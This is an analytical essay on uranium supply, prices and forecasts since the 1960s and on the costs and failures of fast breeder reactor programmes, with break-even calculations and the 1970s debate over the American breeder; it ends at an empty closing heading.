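By the time the new mines were running, utilities were cancelling reactors. Western uranium output peaked in 1980 and stayed above what reactors needed until 1985, according to the World Nuclear Association. Utilities still had to honour their contracts, so their uranium stocks grew. They then drew on those stocks for years and bought less from mines, many of which closed. Uranium from the former Soviet Union reached Western buyers from 1993 and prolonged the surplus. By 2016 American output had fallen to 2.9 million pounds, less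 than 7 per cent of its peak.

The mines that survived tended to have better ore or cheaper methods. In northern Saskatchewan, prospectors found Rabbit Lake in 1968 and McArthur River in 1988. The richest Canadian ore is about 20 per cent uranium, 200 times the grade the World Nuclear Association gives for low-grade ore. In Australia, companies found Ranger in 1969 and Olympic Dam in 1975. Olympic Dam is mainly a copper mine, so copper sales cover much of the cost of digging.

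Kazakhstan became the largest uranium producer by using in-situ leaching, which works where uranium lies in porous, water-bearing sandstone between layers that water cannot easily cross. Miners pump a solution, usually dilute sulphuric acid, down a pattern of wells, and it dissolves the uranium as it seeps through the sandstone. Other wells bring the liquid up to a plant that extracts the uranium and recycles the solution. The method needs no pit, tunnels or crushing mill, so it can make thin, low-grade deposits profitable. It can also contaminate groundwater, and it does not work in hard rock.

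Some of the low-grade American rock that the Geological Survey had counted in 1951 also yielded uranium. From 1981 to 1992, fertiliser companies in Florida recovered an average of just over 1,000 tonnes a year from phosphate, up to a fifth of American output. Low prices ended the business in 1998.

The least predictable source was surplus weapons uranium, which became available after the Cold War ended. Russia agreed to dilute 500 tons of it and sell it as reactor fuel. Weapons uranium is over 90 per cent uranium-235, so a kilogram contains as much of that isotope as about 127 kilograms of natural uranium. It replaces even more natural uranium than that, because an enrichment plant always leaves some uranium-235 behind. Cochran and colleagues write that Russia sold the diluted material fast enough to fuel half of American nuclear capacity. The last delivery came in December 2013, according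 to EIA's *U.S. uranium concentrate production rises as Megatons to Megawatts program ends*.

The nuclear industry also got more electricity from each kilogram of uranium. Reactor operators left fuel in for longer, and enrichment plants extracted more of the uranium-235. According to the World Nuclear Association, the world's nuclear electricity grew 3.6-fold between 1980 and 2008 while uranium use grew only 2.5-fold, so each kilowatt-hour needed about 30 per cent less uranium.

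### What is $8 a pound worth now?

Comparing the AEC's prices with later ones requires an adjustment for inflation. The American consumer price index averaged 34.8 in 1968 and is about 330 in 2026. The AEC's constant price of $8 a pound is therefore worth

8 × 330 / 34.8 ≈ $76

in today's money. The latest market price is higher. Lenta.ru's *Цены на важнейший для ядерной энергетики металл выросли* (2026), a Russian news report, gives $90.25 a pound in mid-November, up 10.5 per cent since the start of the year. That is about a fifth more than the AEC's $8 after inflation.

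The next table gives other prices in 1968 dollars. The averages are EIA figures for the prices American utilities paid across all their purchases that year.

| Date | Price | Dollars per pound at the time | 1968 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Spot peak | about 43 | about 23 |
| 2003 | Utilities' average | 10.81 | 2.0 |
| Mid-2007 | Spot peak | about 136 | about 23 |
| 2011 | Utilities' average | 55.64 | 8.6 |
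| 2020 | Utilities' average | 33.27 | 4.5 |
| 2025 | Utilities' average | 58.46 | 6.3 |
| November 2026 | Market price | 90.25 | 9.5 |

The second peak resembled the first. Stockpiles were running down, the Russian deal was due to end, and investors expected a nuclear revival. Spot prices rose thirteenfold between early 2003 and mid-2007. They then fell, and fell further after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, to around $20 a pound in 2016 and 2017. The 2007 peak barely affected most utilities, because they buy mainly on long-term contracts. That year they paid an average of $88.25 a pound for spot deliveries and $24.45 for deliveries under long-term contracts.

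These prices also roughly separate the AEC's error about demand from its error about supply. Correcting the demand forecast alone lowers the model's price for 2020 from $42.50 to $17.50. The remaining drop, to the $4.50 that utilities actually paid, comes from supply: imports, better mining methods, old stocks and uranium from weapons. But the two errors were not independent. Utilities had stocks to run down because they had bought uranium for reactors they then cancelled, so part of the supply error resulted from the lower demand.

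### Was the forecast wrong or only early?

Uranium is no longer cheap by the standard of 1968, and some analysts expect a lasting shortage. Kitco's *Uranium miners* (2026), a commentary by the investment firm Sprott, puts the price in new long-term contracts at a record $96 a pound. Sprott manages uranium funds and gains if investors expect a shortage. It notes that 39 countries have endorsed a goal of at least tripling nuclear capacity by 2050, and that AI data centres are adding to demand for steady power. New mines commonly take 15 to 20 years to go from identification to production. By Sprott's account, prices have roughly tripled since 2020, while mine output has grown by only about 50 per cent.

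Industry forecasts also project rising demand. Rosatom Newsletter's *Uranium*, published by the Russian state nuclear company, cites a World Nuclear Association scenario in which nuclear capacity reaches 746 gigawatts by 2040 and uranium demand rises from 67,000 tonnes a year to more than 150,000. Sprott quotes the association's figure of 1,457 gigawatts by 2050 if governments meet their targets. A gigawatt of capacity now typically needs 160 tonnes of uranium a year, so at that rate 1,457 gigawatts would need about 233,000 tonnes.

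The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) and the International Atomic Energy Agency jointly publish the standard survey of uranium supply, the "Red Book", every two years. The World Nuclear Association's higher total of 7.9 million tonnes comes from the 2024 edition, *Uranium 2024*, which the NEA's *Sufficient uranium resources exist* summarises. That total would last about 118 years at the present rate of use, but only 34 years at 233,000 tonnes a year, which is less than the working life of many reactors. *Uranium 2024* also describes the total as largely unchanged since the previous edition. On this reading, the AEC was right that a large nuclear industry would strain the supply of cheap ore, but wrong mainly about when the industry would become large.

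The evidence for a uranium shortage in 2026 is weaker than the headlines suggest. At the end of 2025, American utilities had contracts for up to 174 million pounds of U3O8 over the next ten years and still needed another 186 million, according to EIA. An earlier Mining.com article, *US nuclear plants face widening uranium supply gap, EIA warns*, treated a similar figure of 184 million pounds as a possible shortage. That figure measures what utilities have yet to order, not whether miners could supply it. *US nuclear reactor operators bought less U3O8, held more inventory in 2025* (S&P Global, 2026) reports that purchases fell by 16 per cent that year while stocks rose by 9 per cent. Those stocks, 170 million pounds including what suppliers hold, would last about four years at the rate American reactors loaded fuel in 2025.

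No one in this debate seems to think the ore is missing. Sprott itself writes that the question is whether companies can finance and open mines in time. The Red Book also calls for investment, and World Nuclear News' *Invest now to secure long-term uranium future, Red Book says* reports that spending on exploration and mine development has begun to rise after a decline. That looks more like the 1970s, when high prices brought new mines within a few years, than like the permanent climb in the AEC's model, though permits and construction may well take longer now. The demand forecasts also deserve some suspicion, since tripling nuclear capacity is a political goal and the last generation of such projections was about ten times too high.

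Uranium could still become scarce later this century if governments build the reactors they have promised. But for the AEC's decision, a forecast that was decades too early was about as unhelpful as a wrong one, because at the agency's 7 per cent discount rate, $100 saved in 2050 was worth 45 cents in 1970.

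## What did the breeder programmes cost, and could dear uranium have saved them?

Breeders failed for two separate reasons. Uranium stayed cheap, so utilities had little need for a substitute, and breeders proved expensive to build and hard to keep running. If uranium prices had been the only problem, governments would now own working breeders they could use if uranium became expensive.

Cochran and colleagues list four assumptions behind the breeder programmes: uranium would run short, breeders would soon compete with light-water reactors, they would be as safe and reliable, and governments could keep the separated plutonium out of weapons. They conclude that all four were wrong. Only the first concerns uranium. They were writing for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of arms-control experts that has its own reasons to dislike reactors that depend on plutonium, but many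 of their figures come from the reactors' owners and government auditors.

### What governments spent

The Panel puts spending by OECD governments at about $50 billion in 2007 dollars. This covers research, development and demonstration between 1974 and 2007 in eight countries with substantial breeder programmes, and it includes work on other fission reactors. The United States reported $15 billion, Japan $12 billion, Britain $8 billion, Germany $6 billion and Italy $5 billion. France reported only $1 billion, which can't be complete, because one French breeder, Superphénix, cost about $14 billion. The total is therefore too broad to measure breeder spending alone, and it omits much of what France spent.

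Some countries have figures for breeders alone. The French state spent about $17 billion on them between 1960 and 1986, in 2008 dollars. Japan spent ¥1,480 billion up to 2007, or roughly $12.5 billion at that year's exchange rate. A very rough estimate for the Soviet Union and Russia is $12 billion. Congress's auditors put the cost of the American programme at about $2.3 billion by 1975, according to Cochran and colleagues' history of it. That is between $7 billion and $8 billion in 2006 dollars. These four figures total around $50 billion, in slightly different price years. They exclude Britain, Germany, Italy and India, so $50 billion is probably too low for breeders worldwide.

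### Clinch River, Superphénix and Monju

Clinch River, a 350-megawatt reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was the planned American demonstration plant, a step between a smaller test reactor and a full-size commercial prototype. In 1972 the AEC told Congress that it would cost $699 million and start up in 1979. By 1974, when engineers had finished the detailed reference designs, the estimate was $1.7 billion. By September 1983 the project had spent about that much, and the estimate had passed $4 billion, or more than $11,000 per kilowatt. Consumer prices rose about 2.4-fold between 1972 and 1983, so inflation explains less than half of the increase.

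The utilities had promised a fixed contribution, so the government had to pay almost everything above it. President Carter suspended licensing in 1977 and President Reagan restarted it in 1981, but Congress cut off funding in October 1983. By then most of the components were in storage or on order, but the reactor was never built.

France did build its large breeder, Superphénix, on the Rhône east of Lyon. A consortium of European utilities owned it, and its capacity of 1,240 megawatts made it the only commercial-sized breeder in the world. Its construction cost rose by 80 per cent, to about $9.5 billion in 2008 dollars. The reactor began supplying electricity in January 1986. In May 1987 operators found a major sodium leak in a tank used for moving fuel. They could not repair it and needed almost two years to develop another way of loading fuel and get it approved. In July 1990 a faulty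 compressor let air into the sodium, which took eight months to purify, and that December the roof of the turbine hall collapsed under snow.

The owners asked to restart in mid-1991, but a French court had just cancelled the operating licence, and the government did not issue a new one until July 1994. An argon leak stopped the reactor again seven months after it restarted. It produced its last electricity in December 1996, and a new government that included the Green Party abandoned the reactor. Over eleven years it had generated 8.2 billion kilowatt-hours, less than 7 per cent of what it could have produced at full power. Its total cost, including dismantling, comes to about $1.70 per kilowatt-hour. By the Panel's figures, a new light-water reactor would have produced electricity for about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

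Japan's Monju was a 280-megawatt prototype, intended as a step between a small experimental reactor and commercial plants. It started up in April 1994. In December 1995 vibrations broke a temperature sensor in one of its sodium pipes, and about three tonnes of sodium leaked and burned. Nobody was hurt and no radioactivity escaped, but the operator tried to cover up the accident. Public outcry and lawsuits then kept the reactor closed for more than fourteen years. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Fast Neutron Reactors*, it restarted in May 2010 but soon stopped again because of a mechanical fault. The government confirmed in December 2016 that it would dismantle the plant.

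Monju cost ¥590 billion to build, up from an estimate of ¥400 billion. Japanese utilities agreed to pay what a light-water reactor of the same capacity would have cost, which came to ¥109 billion. Monju therefore cost more than five times as much per kilowatt as a light-water reactor, though part of the difference is due to its small size. Over fifty years, Japan's target date for commercial breeders moved from 1970 to 2050.

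Some breeders did better. The American EBR-II ran for thirty years, and Phénix, the smaller French plant that preceded Superphénix, worked well until the end of the 1980s. Phénix then had a series of unexplained power disturbances, and by 2007 it had produced only 45 per cent of its potential output.

### Why sodium was expensive

Many of these troubles come from the sodium coolant. Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, yet in a breeder it has to boil water through a thin metal wall. The sodium flowing through the core also becomes intensely radioactive, so designers add a second sodium circuit between the core and the steam generators to prevent a leak in the generators from spreading radioactive sodium. The Russian BN-600 contains about 50 per cent more structural material than a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, although it produces only 600 megawatts.

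Sodium reactors are also slow to repair. Workers may have to remove the fuel, drain the sodium and flush out what remains without causing an explosion, which can take months or years. In a light-water reactor, they can flood the space above the core and use periscopes and cameras to guide their tools through the water.

Engineers knew about the problems with sodium-cooled reactors before the AEC made its forecasts. In 1956 Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the American nuclear submarine programme, decided to replace the sodium-cooled reactor in one of his submarines with a water-cooled one. He called sodium-cooled reactors "expensive to build, complex to operate" and slow to repair.

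### How expensive would uranium have to be?

A breeder saves uranium but costs more to build, so there is some uranium price at which the two cancel out. Cochran and colleagues supply the figures needed to estimate it, though they do not carry the calculation through. Demonstration breeders typically cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as light-water reactors. They assumed that mass production would reduce the difference to 25 per cent, or about $1,000 per kilowatt on top of $4,000. If investors need 10 per cent of that back each year, and the plant runs 90 per cent of the time, the extra cost is

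$1,000 × 0.10 / (8,760 hours × 0.90) ≈ 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour

A light-water reactor gets about 47,000 kilowatt-hours from each kilogram of natural uranium. At $130 a kilogram, the uranium costs it

$130 / 47,000 ≈ 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour

That is only about 5 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new plant, so even free uranium would not pay for a reactor that costs 25 per cent more. For the uranium bill to match the extra construction cost, the price would have to rise to

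$130 × 1.3 / 0.3 ≈ $560 a kilogram

which is about $215 per pound of U3O8. The two great price peaks, in 1978 and 2007, each reached about $137 a pound in the same 2007 dollars. After inflation, the break-even price is about four times the price in November 2026.

The estimate leaves out the rest of the fuel cycle. A breeder avoids the cost of enrichment, but its owner pays for reprocessing spent fuel and making new fuel from plutonium. A 2005 study by Matthew Bunn and others, which Cochran and colleagues cite, included these costs and found a break-even uranium price of $340 a kilogram for a breeder that cost only $200 more per kilowatt. The construction difference accounts for about $120 of that, which leaves about $220 for the fuel cycle. Adding this $220 to the first estimate gives roughly $800 a kilogram, though the two studies use different assumptions.

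The next table changes one assumption at a time. It uses unrounded inputs, which put the starting figure at $600 instead of $560.

| Assumption | Break-even price, dollars per kilogram of uranium |
|---|---|
| Breeder costs $1,000 more per kilowatt | 600 |
| Breeder costs $200 more per kilowatt | 120 |
| Breeder costs twice as much as a light-water reactor | 2,400 |
| Investors need 5 per cent a year instead of 10 | 300 |
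| Breeder runs 80 per cent of the time, light-water reactor 90 | 970 |
| Reprocessing and plutonium fuel included | 800 |

Cheap finance helps breeders a great deal, which may be one reason only governments have built large ones. Reliability matters about as much. If a breeder runs 80 per cent of the time instead of 90, the uranium price at which it can compete rises by $370 a kilogram. Superphénix, Monju and Phénix all ran far less than 80 per cent of the time.

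The break-even price of $560 a kilogram is about $36 a pound in 1968 dollars. In the AEC's price schedule, uranium reached that price only after the country had used 1.8 million tons of U3O8, and actual use up to 2020 was about 1.1 million tons. With the fuel cycle included, the break-even price rises to about $52 a pound, slightly above the highest price in the schedule. So even if American uranium had become as expensive as the AEC expected, breeders at these costs would not have paid for themselves.

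The $1,000 premium, however, is a quarter of the cost of a modern light-water reactor, and the AEC had expected all reactors to be much cheaper. It put the cost of building a breeder at 3.2 mills per kilowatt-hour. A quarter of that is 0.8 mills, which uranium at about $14 a pound would have offset, before counting reprocessing costs. In the AEC's schedule, uranium passed that price at the millionth ton. Expensive uranium could have made a breeder with a 25 per cent premium competitive, but only if the nuclear industry had kept its construction costs down. It did not, so each percentage point of premium became a larger sum for fuel savings to cover.

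Until late 1975, government planners assumed that breeders would eventually cost no more than light-water reactors. By 1977 they expected breeders to remain 25 to 75 per cent more expensive, which put the break-even uranium price at $450 to $1,350 a kilogram in 2006 dollars, according to Cochran and colleagues.

### The case for continuing

Defenders of the breeder argue that it was never properly tested, because countries built one or two of each design, stopped, and lost the experience. Russia kept building, and its costs do seem to have fallen. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the Russian chapter of the Panel's report, cites a 2007 estimate that the BN-800 would cost 40 per cent more per kilowatt than a standard Russian light-water reactor. The World Nuclear Association now puts its capital cost at 20 per cent more than that of a newer light-water model. If a light-water reactor costs $4,000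 a kilowatt, those premiums imply break-even uranium prices of about $950 and $480 a kilogram, excluding reprocessing costs. This is real progress if both estimates are right, but the Panel had already allowed for most of it by assuming a 25 per cent premium.

Pshakin rejects the Panel's pessimism about the future of breeders, and the report carries a disclaimer to that effect. He thinks the Soviet programme solved most of the technical problems in its first forty years. But he expected electricity from the BN-800 to be much more expensive than from a light-water reactor, so he disagrees with his co-authors more about the potential of breeders than about their cost.

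The association also blames politics, writing that France closed Superphénix "on political grounds". Politicians did end the project, but the reactor had already performed very badly. Even excluding the three years it spent waiting for a licence, it produced only about 9 per cent of its potential output. Its best year was its last, when it reached about a third of full output.

Energy security is a better argument for breeders, because the market price of uranium does not reflect what a country would lose if its suppliers cut it off. President Giscard d'Estaing said that with breeders, France's own uranium would give it energy reserves comparable to Saudi Arabia's. But most countries could protect themselves more cheaply by stockpiling uranium. A one-gigawatt light-water reactor needs about 180 tonnes a year, which costs $23 million at $130 a kilogram. The extra $1 billion for a breeder of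 the same size would buy more than forty years' supply. Stockpiling was much harder for India, which could buy little uranium abroad for decades after its 1974 nuclear test.

More recently, supporters have argued that fast reactors could help dispose of nuclear waste. Fast neutrons can split plutonium and other long-lived heavy elements that slow neutrons mostly leave intact. According to the association, plutonium-240, for example, has a 55 per cent chance of fission in a fast reactor and a 1 per cent chance in an ordinary one. A country that destroyed these elements on a large scale would need 40 to 75 gigawatts of fast reactors for every 100 gigawatts of light-water reactors. In 1996 the National Academy of Sciences found that the costs would be very high and the benefits marginal, and that reducing the world's stock of these elements by 99 per cent would take hundreds of years. A reactor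 built for this purpose consumes more fissile material than it makes, so it is not a breeder.

The association itself accepts that fast reactors are expensive, and that they would make economic sense only if uranium prices were fairly high or if the reactors were used to burn waste. France shelved its plan for a successor to Superphénix in 2019.

### Russia, India and China today

India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor, a 500-megawatt plant at Kalpakkam, first sustained a chain reaction on 6 April 2026. The Department of Atomic Energy's *Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam, Tamil Nadu attains First Criticality* (2026) presents this as a step towards long-term energy security. India has little uranium but a lot of thorium, and it wants breeders to make the fissile material needed to start a later generation of thorium reactors. Construction began in 2004, with completion planned for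 2010. The cost has more than doubled, to about ₹82 billion, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026).

China has run a 20-megawatt experimental fast reactor since 2010. The World Nuclear Association lists a 600-megawatt demonstration plant at Xiapu, in Fujian province, as operating since 2023. Construction of a second unit there began in 2020, and China plans a commercial design of 1,000 megawatts or more from 2034.

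Russia has the longest record. The BN-600 has supplied electricity since 1980, and the association says it is reputed to have the best operating record of any Russian nuclear unit. It also had 27 sodium leaks by 1997, 14 of which caused fires. Its designers had put the steam generators in separate bunkers and included a spare, so operators could repair one while the reactor kept running. The larger BN-800 started up in 2014 and has run entirely on plutonium-uranium fuel since 2022. Russia is also building a 300-megawatt reactor cooled by lead, which, unlike sodium, does not burn.

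But Russia no longer puts much emphasis on breeding. The BN-600 runs mainly on enriched uranium, and the BN-800 has no uranium blanket and has been burning surplus plutonium. Designers first planned for the next model, the 1,220-megawatt BN-1200, to make 1.2 atoms of new fissile material for each one it used, and later as many as 1.45. To improve safety and reduce construction costs, they have since cut the target to about one, enough for the reactor to replace its own fuel but not to start another.

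## Who disputed the forecasts at the time, and why did spending continue?

By the spring of 1977, six years before Congress stopped the American programme, outside critics had identified most of the errors in the case for the breeder. Much of their evidence came from the government. In June 1973 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to prepare an environmental statement for the whole programme, and in 1974 the agency published a draft containing its third cost-benefit analysis. According to the later history by Cochran and colleagues, the AEC was then projecting about 2,000 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity for 2008. That capacity would have supplied four times the electricity the country actually used in 2008.

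Thomas Cochran had been arguing with the AEC for years by then. He told Congress in 1975 that he had written a critique of the breeder's economics and environmental effects at Resources for the Future (*Statement of Dr. Thomas B. Cochran Before the Joint Economic Committee*, 1975). He joined the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental law firm, in 1973.

In 1975 a new agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), took over the AEC's research. When President Carter ordered a review of the breeder two years later, an ERDA official chose a steering committee of 13 people. Four of them disagreed with the rest and wrote a separate report: Cochran, the former environment official Russell Train, and the Princeton physicists Frank von Hippel and Robert Williams. In *Proliferation Resistant Nuclear Power Technologies* (Cochran, Train and colleagues, 1977), they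 complained that most of the other members were known supporters of the programme, and they collected the work of other critics.

### The demand forecast collapses

The dissenters listed the government's successive forecasts of nuclear capacity in 2000. The last two rows add their own forecast and the actual figure.

| Date of forecast | Nuclear capacity in 2000, gigawatts |
|---|---|
| December 1972 | 1,200 |
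| November 1974 | 1,090 |
| April 1975 | 625 to 1,250 |
| April 1976 | 450 to 800 |
| October 1976 | 380 to 620 |
| March 1977 | 300 to 400 |
| The dissenters, April 1977 | about 200, at most 250 |
| Actual | 98 |

These revisions removed the original reason for hurrying. A one-gigawatt light-water reactor needed about 5,250 tons of U3O8 over thirty years, so 1,000 of them would need more than 5 million tons. ERDA officially estimated that American ore could supply 3.7 million tons at up to $30 a pound. But 350 reactors would need only 1.8 million tons, about half of that supply.

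Von Hippel and Williams thought that even 350 gigawatts was too high. ERDA's middle forecast had electricity use growing by 5 per cent a year. When the two physicists asked for the supporting analysis, officials referred them to a report by the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association. That report assumed that the price of electricity would fall by almost 40 per cent by 2000. Von Hippel and Williams expected the price to rise by about 65 per cent after inflation and the economy to grow more slowly than before. They forecast that electricity use would grow by about 3 per cent a year.

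Electricity generation grew by about 2.8 per cent a year between 1975 and 2000. Electricity was cheaper in 2000 than in 1975 after inflation, and the economy grew faster than the physicists thought likely. Both should have pushed demand above their forecast, but it stayed below because Americans reduced the electricity needed for each dollar of output by more than even the physicists expected. They were right that the economy could grow without energy use growing as fast, although they still forecast twice as much nuclear capacity as utilities built.

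### The dispute over ore

As demand forecasts fell, supporters of the breeder relied more on doubts about supply. An ERDA task force suggested that prospectors might never find half of the official estimate of 3.7 million tons. It based this on a private communication from five geologists working on CONAES, a large energy study for the National Academies.

Several economists thought the official estimates of uranium supply were too low. Mark Sharefkin of Resources for the Future reviewed the government's cost-benefit studies for Congress in 1976. In a summary quoted by the dissenters, he wrote that the uranium analyses left out major influences on future supply and had a built-in pessimistic bias. He also concluded from the lower demand forecasts that the breeder could wait. Vince Taylor, of the consultancy Pan Heuristics, argued in "Uranium Scarcity: Myth or Reality?", a paper for the steering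 committee, that the country was far from running short. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, surveyed the industry and concluded that ERDA's estimates were probably too low by about a factor of two, partly because companies had not reported recent finds.

The 1977 Ford-Mitre study, by a group of experts sponsored by the Ford Foundation, also considered the estimates of uranium supply too low. It concluded that the country could postpone breeders for several decades, into the next century. The group estimated that the delay would cost less than 1 per cent of national income in the worst case and about 0.1 per cent under likelier assumptions. It favoured continuing research as insurance but cancelling the Clinch River reactor, and warned that a premature demonstration could harm the breeder's prospects.

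Later events supported these critics on price but did not show that the United States had more ore than ERDA thought, because cheap imports gave companies little reason to look for more.

The best case for caution about uranium came from CONAES. A utility that orders a reactor needs fuel for decades, and it cannot rely on ore that geologists only hope to find. The National Academies' *Nuclear Power*, a chapter of the CONAES final report, says the study's uranium group advised planners in 1977 to count on no more than 1.8 million tons of American U3O8. The main committee later raised the figure to 2.4 million, enough to fuel about 400 gigawatts of light-water reactors for their lifetimes. One of the study's panels thought it reasonable to plan for 4 per cent annual growth in electricity. At that rate the country would have needed almost 2,000 gigawatts of capacity of all kinds by 2010, and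 nuclear capacity could easily have exceeded 400. Since a new type of reactor takes decades to develop, waiting for proof of a shortage might have meant starting too late.

But the reactors in operation, under construction or planned in 1979 totaled only 193 gigawatts, and over the previous three years cancellations had offset new orders. At 6,000 tons per gigawatt, the ratio in the committee's figures, even 1.8 million tons would have supplied 300 gigawatts. The geologists' caution was reasonable, but it did not justify a breeder by the 1990s. According to the study, the rate of mining was a nearer constraint, because without a national effort mines would struggle to produce fast enough for much more than 200 gigawatts by 2010.

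### What would the breeder itself cost?

Critics also disputed the assumption that breeders would soon cost no more to build than ordinary reactors. They had early evidence from the Fast Flux Test Facility, a sodium-cooled reactor in Washington State for testing breeder fuel. Congress authorised it in 1967 at $87.5 million, with full power due in 1974. By 1975 the estimate was $933 million, and the reactor did not start until 1980.

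Supporters of the breeder cited the work of the economist Alan Manne, whose model of the energy system the Ford-Mitre group also used. The model could not settle the dispute, because the breeder came out as unnecessary under the group's assumptions and very valuable under those Manne published in 1976. He projected that electricity use would reach 10 trillion kilowatt-hours by 2005 and double again by 2013, and that utilities would add 1,500 gigawatts of breeders between 2000 and 2014. He also assumed that a breeder would cost 17 per cent more than a light-water reactor, when industry estimates ranged from 25 to 60 per cent. The dissenters called his projections "absurd". American generation has since levelled off at about 4 trillion kilowatt-hours.

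By 1980 Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory, agreed with much of the criticism. Its report *Comparative Assessment of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (Hardie, Barrett and Freiwald, 1980) gave three reasons to reconsider the breeder: lower demand for nuclear power, higher estimates of uranium, and breeder construction costs that were rising relative to those of light-water reactors. The report estimated that breeder electricity would cost 25.5 mills per kilowatt-hour, while light-water electricity would cost 19.8 mills with uranium at $40 a pound and 24.3 mills with uranium at $100. Extending these figures gives a break-even uranium price of about $116 a pound in 1978 dollars, almost three times that year's peak. In 1968 dollars it is about $62, above the highest price in the AEC's original schedule.

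### Was it better to wait?

Nordhaus wrote that if people cannot do without a limited resource and have no backstop to replace it, the date when it runs out is "the time of extinction". His choice of the breeder as the main backstop made it sound indispensable, but his model needs a backstop only when the cheap supply ends, and building one earlier adds cost without benefit. *A retrospective on The Allocation of Energy Resource by William D. Nordhaus* (Koundouri, Reppas and Souliotis, 2015) found that his calculated prices were fairly close to later market prices, with the large exceptions of petroleum products and coal.

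*Waiting for the Breeder* (Manne, 1974), published two years before the projections that the dissenters attacked, used coal as the backstop instead. Manne asked which power stations utilities should build in the 1980s without knowing when a competitive breeder would arrive. He gave it a 25 per cent chance of arriving around 1995, a 25 per cent chance around 2000 and a 50 per cent chance of not arriving by 2025. He used the model to find the plan with the lowest expected cost, requiring the same decisions in every scenario until the uncertainty was resolved.

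In Manne's analysis, the best plan for the 1980s hardly changed with the date the breeder became available, so knowing that date in advance was worth little. Coal could supply the electricity if the breeder failed, so using up cheap uranium would not lead to disaster. A cheaper source of power would still have saved money, but the saving had to be measured against coal, not against a country without electricity. Manne also discounted at 10 per cent, the rate that the White House budget office had told federal agencies to use. At that rate, the benefits in the AEC's 1969 analysis only equalled the costs.

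In a paper on synthetic fuels, another expensive substitute that the government considered after the oil embargo, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin argued that an all-or-nothing choice was a false dilemma. A government should ask whether a technology looks good enough to justify paying for one more step of research. A small decision tree applies this to the breeder. It starts in 1970 and has three branches: uranium becomes expensive when the AEC expected, becomes expensive twenty years later, or stays cheap. The government can choose between three policies:

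- It can commit fully, at the AEC's research cost of $2.5 billion.
- It can spend $0.5 billion on low-level research and decide later whether to build.
- It can buy 100 million pounds of U3O8 at $8 a pound, for $0.8 billion, and hold it for twenty years.

The table shows the net gain in billions of dollars, discounted to 1970 at 7 per cent. The sizes of the small research programme and the stockpile are illustrative, and the other figures come from the AEC's 1969 study.

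| Policy | Expensive on the AEC's schedule | Expensive 20 years later | Stays cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | +6.6 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| Low-level research | +1.4 | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| Uranium stockpile | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

If the shortage comes twenty years late, discounting divides the $9.1 billion benefit by 1.07^20, or 3.87. That leaves $2.4 billion, less than the research cost. A government that has waited can postpone the main research too, which reduces its cost to $0.65 billion:

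9.1 / 3.87 − 2.5 / 3.87 − 0.5 ≈ 1.2

If the shortage arrives when forecast, waiting is expensive. The $1.4 billion is the AEC's estimate of the cost of introducing the breeder in 1990 instead of 1984. The last column reflects the tree's assumption that, when uranium is cheap, the extra cost of breeders over other reactors cancels out their benefit.

The stockpile loses money on every branch because even the AEC's rising prices grew more slowly than 7 per cent a year. But it protects against a sudden shortage like that of the 1970s. At the 1978 peak the stock would have been worth $1.3 billion on the same basis, a gain of $0.5 billion, and it could have fuelled the country's 1980 reactors for five to six years. NRDC later similarly argued that stockpiling was a cheaper and quicker route to energy security. It added that waiting did not waste plutonium, because utilities could store spent fuel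 and recover the plutonium later.

If the second and third branches are equally likely, full commitment has the highest expected value when the AEC's schedule has more than about a one-in-four chance of being right. A reasonable official could have believed in 1969 that the chance was that high. This was much harder to believe by March 1977, when ERDA had cut the forecast for 2000 by about 70 per cent. The tree also favours the breeder by assuming that the research succeeds and that the reactor has the AEC's predicted cost whenever uranium is expensive.

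Taylor (1976), in *Is Plutonium Really Necessary?*, also pointed out that a country that delayed using plutonium and later regretted it would lose only the savings from the years of delay, while one that went ahead and regretted it might find that other countries already had plutonium they could use in weapons. His analysis covered recycling plutonium in light-water reactors, which he expected to reduce the cost of nuclear electricity by less than 1 per cent even in favourable conditions. The same asymmetry applied to breeders, which need separated plutonium or another weapons material.

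### Why the programme continued

The division that wrote the 1969 cost-benefit analysis was also developing the breeder, and its 1968 plan called for a "competitive, self-sustaining" breeder industry. A 1971 congressional report stated that the purpose was "not simply to show that we can build and operate" a breeder, but to have companies ready to build large ones. The court that ordered the environmental statement wrote that rapid commercial use had become "a national mission" (Federal Reporter). Evidence that the country did not need breeders therefore counted against the agency's main project.

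The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) inherited the programme and most of this outlook. In the *Final environmental statement, Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program*, ERDA's administrator found the case for continued research and demonstration amply proven, because the breeder could be "an essentially inexhaustible energy source". But he accepted that ERDA had to solve significant problems before anyone could decide on widespread use. His argument was defensible as a case for research but weaker as a case for building a demonstration plant by a fixed date.

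The commitment also made it harder to fund alternatives. In 1972 Oak Ridge National Laboratory proposed spending $350 million over eleven years on a breeder with fuel dissolved in molten salt. Cochran and colleagues write that the officials whose approval it needed were already heavily committed to the sodium-cooled design. The AEC turned the proposal down, partly to reduce the number of designs it was supporting and partly because the molten-salt reactor would have bred fuel more slowly.

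Utilities had promised $257 million for Clinch River, and Westinghouse had the contract to build the reactor. According to the National Academies, the industry said it would not expand nuclear power much beyond existing orders without a commitment to breeders or something equivalent. E. J. Gornowski, a member of the committee, doubted that everyone in the industry agreed. But the claim gave the breeder a second purpose, which was to guarantee light-water reactors a future. Falling demand for reactors could then seem to strengthen the case for the breeder.

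Supporters also worried about falling behind. Taylor acknowledged in 1976 that European programmes were further along than the American one. France was about to build Superphénix, and Fermi's old prediction that the first country with a breeder would have a competitive advantage was still somewhat persuasive. But that advantage depended on the breeder being profitable, and if it was not, the first country to finish would only have lost its money sooner.

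The most effective argument for continued spending was probably the AEC's 1969 estimate that even a two-year pause would cost far more than it saved. But the AEC based that estimate on the same forecasts of demand and uranium prices that the critics disputed, so anyone who accepted the forecasts would find a pause to check them too expensive.

### How the programme ended

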